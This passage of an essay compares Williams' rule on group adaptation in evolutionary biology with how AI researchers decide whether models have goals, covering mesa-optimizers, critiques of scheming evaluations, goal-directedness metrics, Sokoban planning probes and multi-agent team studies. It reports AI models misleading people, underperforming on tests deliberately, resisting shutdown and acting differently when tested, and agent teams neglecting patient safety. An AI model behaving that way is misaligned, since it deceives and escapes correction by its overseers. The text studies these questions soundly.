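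They propose imagining some genetic variation within the groups and asking whether an individual's own genes would then affect its fitness. A slow zebra placed in a uniformly fast herd would be in more danger than its neighbours, so the herd's success comes from individual speed. If a mechanism represses competition, a mutant would have the same expected fitness as the rest of its group.

This test works well for zebras and aphids, but it is too strict for altruists. A selfish mutant in a group of 100 of Wilson's altruists would have 15 offspring, while the others would average about 13.9. An individual's own genes therefore affect its fitness, so the altruism fails the test, although Sober and Wilson, as well as Gardner and Grafen, consider it a group adaptation in clonal groups. Williams would have accepted a mechanism for self-sacrifice as evidence that a group was functionally organized.

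Okasha and Paternotte also question whether clones are the best case for group adaptation. Members of a clone may differ in expected fitness, for instance because some receive more help. No existing gene gains from this, but a neutral mutation that happened to arise in the favoured members would. If the links must cover such mutations, clonal groups satisfy them only when their members have equal fitness, while groups with complete repression still satisfy them.

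If the links have to hold only for existing genes, clonal groups satisfy them better than groups with repression do. For example, a population could contain groups of four whose members are all type A, all type B or two of each, with the mixed groups producing the most offspring. If the all-A and all-B groups are equally common and equally productive, neither type becomes more common, even though the groups differ in success. This violates the fifth link under repression, but it cannot happen in clonal groups because they are never mixed.

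### Colonies with one queen

The 2009 model left out the permanent division between queens and workers, although insect colonies are the usual examples of adapted groups. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend it to colonies with one breeding queen and sterile workers. All six links hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits.

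If the workers' genes have any influence, the queen must be related to the workers, because sterile workers cannot pass on a gene that improves the colony. Selection can favour such a gene only if the queen also tends to carry it, though even low relatedness is enough. Twyman and Gardner think this helps explain why queens in many species evolved to mate with several males after worker castes had become permanent. Multiple mating makes workers less related to one another, but it may supply a queen with enough sperm to produce a larger workforce.

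All six links fail if workers lay eggs or a second queen breeds, because selection can then act within the colony. Twyman and Gardner say that complete reproductive monopoly by one queen is rare, and that biologists have described it only in some stingless bees and ants. Honeybees do not strictly qualify, since their workers can lay eggs. The model's predictions could still be nearly right for honeybees, but the proof gives no estimate of how much worker reproduction would make them badly wrong.

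### Facts and words

In *Fifty years of illumination about the natural levels of adaptation* (2016), the evolutionary biologist Jacobus Boomsma argued that Williams' theory of adaptation "remains robust today". The Evolution and Medicine Review quotes him as saying that a major theme of Williams' 1966 book was that group selection can change gene frequencies under very restricted conditions, but "can never yield lasting group adaptations" that biologists could not better explain as adaptations of the group's members. If every adaptation counts as an individual adaptation, such an explanation is always available. On Sober and Wilson's definitions, Boomsma's statement is a factual claim, and a single trait that spread mainly because it benefited groups would refute it.

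Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, also says that Williams' theory has lasted, but by "theory" he means Williams' principle. He extends it to any number of levels, from genes to ecosystems, and adds that adaptation at each level "tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels". Gardner's stricter version requires that there be no selection within the adapted unit. Wilson rejects Williams' separate claim that selection at higher levels is almost always weak.

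Wilson still accepts the burden of proof that Williams placed on anyone who claims a higher-level adaptation. He sees no reason to think that beaver ponds evolved to be diverse, even though they shelter many species, because dams protect the beavers themselves from predators. He thinks the mites that beetles carry to new breeding sites are a better candidate. A beetle may carry hundreds of mites of up to five species, and mites that harm their beetle send out fewer descendants. Whole communities of mites can therefore compete with one another, but researchers would have to measure whether this competition outweighs the competition among mites on each beetle.

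The two camps would generally predict the same changes in gene frequency for the mites, the bees or Wilson's altruists. They could agree on every offspring count and still disagree about whether universal altruism is an individual adaptation, because that depends on what they mean by "individual selection". How much internal conflict a group can have and still count as adapted is also partly a matter of definition. But how much conflict a particular group has is a question of fact, and so is whether a trait spread because it made groups more productive.

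Gardner and Grafen's account also suggests that complex group-level design should appear only where there is almost no conflict within the group. Biologists might test this by comparing ant species that have one breeding queen with related species that have several. Clarke doubts that they can settle the matter, because "design" is too vague and nobody has said how much selection within groups is negligible. Williams' own tests for good design had the same weakness.

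## The same rule applied to AI

AI researchers also have to decide when behaviour that looks purposeful is evidence of a purpose. Under a rule like Williams', they would ascribe a goal only to the smallest mechanism that explains the behaviour.

Suppose a company runs a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An operator tells the team to stop, but it keeps working. One explanation is that the team has the goal of staying in operation. The rule is a reason to doubt this explanation on two grounds, because "smallest" can mean a simpler kind of cause or a smaller system. A simpler cause might be a habit of finishing tasks or a misread instruction. A smaller system might be one agent that has a goal while the others follow routines.

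The simpler-cause reading resembles Morgan's canon, and the smaller-system reading resembles Williams' lowest-level rule. The two readings can conflict, because a goal in one agent involves a smaller system than a habit shared by the whole team but is a more complicated kind of cause. Most of the argument about AI has been about simpler causes.

### Yudkowsky's foxes

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the dispute over group selection as a warning. He imagines someone designing a toy ecology in which the foxes eat all the rabbits and then starve. The obvious fix is to make foxes that limit their own breeding. In his view, Wynne-Edwards and others started from this attractive solution and then looked for a reason natural selection would produce it.

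Yudkowsky's evidence was Wade's experiment with flour beetles. He writes that when Wade selected for small populations, the adults ate eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. This oversimplifies the result, because cannibalism accounted for only part of the response. But his point still holds as long as cannibalism was one way to keep a population small and people hoping for peaceful restraint were unlikely to think of it.

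Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) explains why group selectionists were unlikely to predict cannibalism. A tribe facing a food shortage might agree to have one child per couple, but nobody would suggest eating the neighbours' daughters. Human brains search for solutions that people would like, but natural selection does not. Yudkowsky had seen the same mistake in discussions of AI, where people responded to his claim that an AI need not work as humans do by giving reasons why any AI would have to.

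Williams asked whether a trait had a purpose for the group at all, whereas Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a process will produce the purposes we would choose. Someone who follows Yudkowsky's advice can still conclude that an AI system has a goal, and may worry more about it because the goal could be one that no human would have.

### Optimized or optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer, rather than the cap itself, searched for a way to do so.

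Training is an optimizer in this sense because it adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the network's score on some task. The resulting network may apply rules of thumb, or it may itself search through plans, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They compare training to evolution, but only as an analogy. Evolution favoured plants and people for passing on their genes. Plants do this through fixed responses, while people make plans, which for some people include not having children.

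The effect that training optimized a system to produce is close to what Williams called a function. A goal, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, also requires the system to search for ways to achieve it. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, but it does not search for ways to pump. Evidence that training shaped an AI system to produce some effect would therefore not show that the system has a goal.

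Behaviour alone would not show it either, because their definition concerns internal structure. Many researchers use a looser standard and call a system goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome. A system could meet this standard without any internal search. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

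The difference between a goal and a habit matters most in new situations. In one of their examples, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the second agent skilfully navigates to a red object instead of a door. An agent that had only memorized a sequence of turns would probably get lost.

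### The chimpanzee comparison

By 2025, several research groups had reported that AI models were "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reports described models that misled people, deliberately did badly on tests or interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared these reports with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

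Research on ape language had seemed a great success. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She might have been coining a name, or signing for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that apes could use language, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs about wanting an orange, had no grammar. Terrace proposed that Nim had just learned that making lots of signs brought food sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

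Summerfield and colleagues found four similar problems in research on scheming, and made a recommendation for each.

| Problem in scheming research | Counterpart in ape research | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | Stories such as "water bird" | Report how often the behaviour occurs, and in what circumstances |
| Few hypotheses or control conditions | No estimate of what chance or prompting would produce | Include conditions that could support a more ordinary explanation |
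| Unclear theory | No agreed standard for what counts as language | Define scheming, and find out which training and instructions produce it |
| Exaggerated interpretation | Treating strings of signs as sentences | Use words such as "pretend" only where the evidence supports them |

They explain the trouble with anecdotes by imagining a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern of them would suggest cheating. Models also shouldn't be judged against perfect behaviour, because random variation will make any model depart from it sometimes.

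Their best argument concerns the stories that researchers build around a test. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may sometimes do one and sometimes the other, which sounds sinister. Researchers can test a simpler explanation, that conflicting instructions cause the wavering, by telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the frightening result would owe more to the story than to anything in the model.

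On language, they point out that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes has no information about whether the computer it runs on is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, since we learn little from the performance about how the actor behaves offstage.

### Replies from the field

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the paper showed that the tests used a flawed method designed to grab headlines, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025). Summerfield and colleagues had claimed less than that. They used what Sober calls the razor of silence: they did not conclude that models scheme, but they did not deny it either. They praised some of the studies and gave three reasons why scheming might well occur. Badly specified rewards often lead to unwanted behaviour, the text that models learn from is full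 of human schemes, and AI agents already set intermediate aims that nobody gave them.

Some researchers who had run the tests thought the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research told Transformer that he felt "lumped in", since Summerfield and colleagues had singled out his study for its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann said that AI changes so fast that the field will keep needing quick, less rigorous exploration as well as careful experiments. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with chimpanzees does not hold on this point, because the apes were not becoming more capable every few months.

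Aengus Lynch, who led one of the best-known studies, said his team had deliberately built a shocking demonstration to teach people about the risks. That is a good defence if the claim is only that a model is capable of something harmful, because a single clear case can show this. A single case can't show that the model tends to do it, but "scheming" suggests a tendency and, according to the Oxford researcher Harry Mayne, requires intent.

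The advice about language met more resistance. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* accepted that words such as "thinking" can mislead, but defended them as often clearer than a long mechanical description. The comparison with actors can also support this defense. If a model plays the same helpful assistant in almost every conversation, users are dealing with that character, and it is reasonable to ask what the character will do.

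A 2026 forum post, *Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior*, proposes that people write "goal-like" and "deception-like" when they describe language models. One reader asked when anyone could drop the "-like", since nobody says that a bomb exhibited explosion-like behaviour. The author replied that the burden of proof lies with whoever drops it, which is almost exactly what Williams meant by an onerous concept. But the post also states flatly that language models have no goals, and that denial needs evidence too.

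### Is the simpler cause the likelier one?

Those who urge restraint have good evidence of a bias. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more common. They describe the habit as automatic, even among experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that experts' language can beg the question by implying the understanding or agency in dispute. A burden of proof is a sensible correction for this bias, as it was when biologists too readily saw benefits to the species.

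Some critics go further and treat behaviour as no evidence of an ability such as deception unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this policy leads to the absurd result that passing a behavioural test would count against the system having an internal feature that deception requires, while failing would count in favour. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having the feature, and half of the systems with the feature can deceive. The chance that the system can deceive is then 5%. Suppose also that 90% of the systems that have the feature and pass the test can deceive. If passing must leave the chance that the system can deceive at 5% while we do not know whether it has the feature, the chance that it has the feature must fall from 10% to about 5.6%, because 5.6% × 90% is about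 5%.

Rushing also considers a milder policy, under which behaviour is only very weak evidence. He thinks it leads either to the same absurdity or to the view that sophisticated behaviour is very common. I don't think the second result is absurd for language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so they can produce sophisticated text in many different ways.

Another objection, from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), is that parsimony decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "Training produced this output" may be simpler than an explanation by beliefs and goals, but it is true of everything a model does, and people usually offer it after seeing the output. An explanation by a goal could be worth its extra complexity if it predicts what the model will do next.

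Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a rule of thumb that training rewarded (such as "finish the task"), and pursuing a real internal goal as four possible causes of the same worrying behaviour. If all four make the behaviour equally likely, seeing it should not change anyone's view of which is the cause. Likewise, seeing a trait that benefits both the individual and the group should not change anyone's view of whether individual or group selection produced it.

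The choice then depends on how common each cause is, and Williams was better placed to judge that. He had a theory of what produces adaptations, and separate arguments that selection between groups is weak. Supporters of the AI rule can also point to a known cause, since developers do train models to follow instructions and to imitate human writing, but they have no separate argument that the rival cause is uncommon. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces optimizers were "very poorly understood", so nobody could say that goals were rare.

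### Is the smaller system the safer guess?

The smaller-system reading fits AI even less well. Williams started at a low level because alleles compete within a population, and an allele can spread while harming the group. The parts of a neural network do not compete in this way. Training scores the output of the whole network and adjusts each part according to its effect on that score. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a subsystem or a little agent inside it.

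If training selects whole networks, then by Williams' principle the whole network is a natural place to expect design, and attributing design to smaller parts is not automatically the safer guess. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result. It also concerns function more directly than goals, because a network shaped as a whole may still be a collection of habits.

For a team of agents, the result of the same inference depends on what the developers scored. If they trained each agent on its own results and only later combined the agents, an effect of the team may be a side effect, like the safety of Williams' herd of fleet deer. If they trained the agents together on a joint score, the agents may have learned to divide the work, like his imaginary sentinels and decoys. An investigator who examined each agent separately could then find nothing wrong and miss what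 the team does.

### Belief and precaution

Both kinds of mistake do harm. If researchers see goals that are not there, they may work on the wrong problems, and governments may adopt poor policies. Talk of a rogue AI can also distract from what people did. In 2026 Scientific American reported on agents that had broken into computer systems. Their developers had built them to find security flaws and put them in permissive environments. One critic said the agents had done what people asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, was more troubled that they had repeatedly chosen routes their operators did not want.

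Missing a real goal could be much worse, particularly in a powerful system that hides it. Animal research also offers the opposite lesson to the Washoe case. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recalls that fear of anthropomorphism once led scientists to deny that animals had complex minds, and that later research found complex cognition in apes, crows, octopuses and even honeybees.

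Summerfield and colleagues reject the view, held by some, that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming, because the importance of an outcome does not make it more probable. High stakes can still justify acting on a small probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has a dangerous goal, which would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody noticed. Monitoring that reliably prevents the harm has an expected benefit of 50 units. If its drawbacks are equivalent to 10 units of harm, the developer should monitor the system while still believing that it probably has no such goal. Delaying the system's release, with drawbacks equivalent to 200 units, would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded 20%.

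Gupta and colleagues similarly hold that different kinds of evidence justify different responses and claims. Evidence that a model shows a behaviour is enough for monitoring, further investigation and public disclosure. Evidence that the behaviour reliably does harm in realistic conditions strengthens the case for restricting the model's use. To claim that the model intends the harm, researchers need experiments that intervene on the proposed cause and rule out alternatives. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence have delayed action before, for instance on tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that rigour applies to how researchers describe uncertainty, and that deciding how to act under it is a separate question of precaution.

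*Scheming in the wild* (2026) combines the two attitudes. It acknowledges that many experiments are contrived and calls for more evidence about what models tend to do, but it still treats the findings so far as signs of a risk that could become catastrophic.

If researchers repeatedly report that an AI has a goal when it only misread its instructions, people may ignore them when they find a real one. Some precautions, such as limiting an agent's access to other computers, reduce the damage it can do whether the cause is a habit, a mistake or a goal. Rewriting an ambiguous instruction helps only if the instruction was the problem, so a developer who settles on that explanation too early may leave a goal in place.

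## Tests for goals in AI systems

To tell a goal from a habit, researchers need either a situation where the two lead to different actions or evidence of how the system chooses what to do.

### Scoring behaviour against a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it is optimizing a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

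A goal alone does not settle what to predict, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could reach. For each level they take the most random way of acting that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) They then keep whichever prediction fits the system best. The formula is

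MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π′(*D* | Pa) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual behavior, and π′ is a candidate prediction of that behavior. *D* is a decision, Pa is what the system can respond to when making it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, E averages over the system's actual behavior, and "max" picks the best candidate.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate gives a move towards the cheese an 80% chance.

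- Goal hypothesis: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Random choice: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that goes there half the time scores 0. Scores add up over decisions. A mouse that goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten scores 1.93 in total, so its moves are about seven times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random choice (*e*^1.93 = 6.9).

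MEG therefore compares a goal with chance rather than with a habit. A mouse with only a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would score the full 0.69. So would a mouse that always avoided the cheese, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well.

Like Williams' test for design, MEG gives more credit for hitting a narrow target. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on an agent that crosses a small grid while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the best possible behaviour fell because more behaviours would have succeeded.

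The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers examine. A system that never varies its actions gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so researchers learn little by scoring a language model against its own text. If they overlook the outcome that a system pursues, its score will be misleadingly low. And the score covers only the circumstances in which they measured it. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze of red doors, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would score the same.

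Changing the circumstances can help show whether a behaviour serves a goal or has another cause. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to move through a grid to a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key every time. They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. From the first version alone, a reader would probably have attributed all the key-fetching to the goal.

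### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that people can describe a goal at many levels of detail. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or may only want to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal gives a different goal that fits the same behaviour, and defining goals precisely enough to tell them apart is rarely practical outside toy examples.

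Their other main objection concerns agents that respond to one another. For example, two mice in the grid might each be able to see what the other does. If the first turns away from the cheese, the second has to judge whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects of the second. Each mouse's decision now depends on the other's, so MEG's method, which handles one decision maker in an indifferent environment, no longer works. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

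Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

No single number can reveal "the" goal of a system, but once researchers have specified two goals, it is a matter of fact which one better predicts the system's behaviour. They can swap the cheese for another kind, or make it available only tomorrow, and see whether the mouse still comes. They will never exclude every refinement of a goal, but most refinements make no practical difference. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will resist being switched off does not need to know whether it would also resist on a public holiday. The problem of the two mice limits what anyone can calculate, but it does not show that there is nothing to find. Simulations would supply the same kind of evidence, since researchers learn from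 them by varying the conditions and comparing the results.

### Plans inside a network

Williams also accepted the structure of a mechanism as evidence of what it was for. The counterpart in an AI system would be machinery that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and uses those predictions to choose among them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found such machinery in a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Training had rewarded the network for playing well, but nobody had given it a model for predicting the effects of its moves.

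Bush and colleagues guessed that, for each square of the board, the network represented the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. To check, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a fixed pattern in a network's activity. Each probe received only the 32 numbers at the network position corresponding to one square. The probes predicted both directions far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already done much of the computation needed to determine its future moves.

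When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive rounds of computation. In some games the network first formed a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five turns, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

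A network might carry information about its future moves without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether altering the plans changed the network's behavior. They built levels where the network normally took a short route instead of a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

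| Layer altered | Player's route, plan pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, plan pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the plan patterns did better in every comparison. The network also still finished the level after the researchers changed its route, as we would expect from a system that chooses means to an end. A memorized sequence of moves would probably have failed. This is good evidence of internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual games.

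Sokoban was also a convenient case, since the network's layout matched the board and the researchers knew where to look. Language models are harder to study. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from their model's activity, and on average 57.9% of its wrong moves were the best moves on the decoded map. The model may have been pursuing the goal square using an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. The model's choices did not change when the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, only when they altered all the layers at once, so the link between the map and the moves is less certain than in Sokoban.

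Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to detect it. This is a reason not to expect a probe built for one network to work on another, but it does not count against the Sokoban result, which came from one network's activity while it played.

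### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, agree that looking inside a model can be informative but deny that it can replace evidence from behaviour. They ask how a probe could distinguish belief from acceptance. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it, and in court the two states lead to much the same conduct. We tell them apart by changing the stakes, which should leave a belief unchanged but may alter what someone accepts. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones has not been tested in this way.

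Intentions raise the same difficulty. Researchers found that a language model writing a couplet had apparently settled on one rhyme, yet another rhyme still influenced the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model had not really committed to the first. Friedman and Duede reply that people who commit to a plan also keep a second one open in case the first fails.

In an example borrowed from neuroscience, nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Similarly, biologists could not tell what the lateral line of fishes was for from its structure alone.

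The Sokoban study supports this argument, even though it is the strongest internal evidence here. Bush and colleagues defined the patterns they looked for by what the player later did, and confirmed them by showing that altering the patterns changed what the player did. But Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects a test. In that case, a probe that researchers have already checked against behaviour elsewhere could reveal what the test misses.

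### Teams that do worse than one agent

Two studies from 2026 compared teams of AI agents with single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built teams from nine copies of the same Claude model. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

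The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from the model's general ability or its results on the other task.

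Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across all models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they account for 84% of it. The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program, and nobody looked after the whole. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

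Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought teams up to the standard of single agents.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares agents that each worked for a different person with one agent that served everybody. The separate agents had no built-in common goal and had to share something scarce. The table gives the results for two Claude models as percentages of the best possible outcome.

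| What the users shared | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A clinic's appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking. A single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

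The causes differed. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before reading its messages, so it had the request in view only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without the rule. At the clinic, giving each agent stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the teams to 95.3% and 91.8%, higher than a single agent had managed without those instructions.

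### What would show a collective goal

The sepsis teams' programs treated fewer patients, as they would if the teams wanted to save money, or if each coder finished its own part and nobody tested the whole. In the second case, the coders would resemble the crowd in Williams' burning theatre, which jams the doors although everyone in it is trying to get out. Changing what individual agents were responsible for, or making them read their messages, removed much of the harm, whereas a team that wanted to save money might have been expected to work around its safety lead. The developers had also trained these models for safety as individuals, so Williams' principle gives no particular reason to expect design at the level of the team.

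The way agents are grouped can change the outcome. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), 24 groups of nine agents sent requests to two facilities, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one condition, all nine members of a group saw the same random number, and in another, each saw a different one. A received nearly the same total number of requests in both conditions (160 and 158). But when agents saw different numbers, choices were better mixed within groups, and nine groups finished every job without needing a goal of their own.

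*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for when a group counts as an agent. Researchers describe the group as a single agent with a goal, change something about its members or circumstances, and see whether the description predicts the group's response. One example is a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic learns only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part has the goal of getting reward, but together they behave like one agent that does.

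They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than if they had ignored the change. It was 95.0% lower when voters paid for the effect of their votes on others, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

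Jørgensen and colleagues' test is easier to pass than Williams' lowest-level rule because it requires only that the goal be a good summary. Under Williams' rule, a national goal would be unnecessary, however convenient for prediction, because the citizens' votes fully explain what each country does.

To meet the stricter standard, researchers would need a response that the agents' own instructions, information and habits do not predict. With the sepsis teams, they could stop one coder from making its part of the program cheaper and watch the other eight. If those coders neglected the work the manager had given them and changed their own parts to bring the cost back down, they would be behaving like the decoys in Williams' imaginary herd. One case might come from an agent that noticed the problem and acted alone. If a team made up for many different obstacles, with different agents stepping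 in each time, its behavior would be much harder to explain without a team goal.
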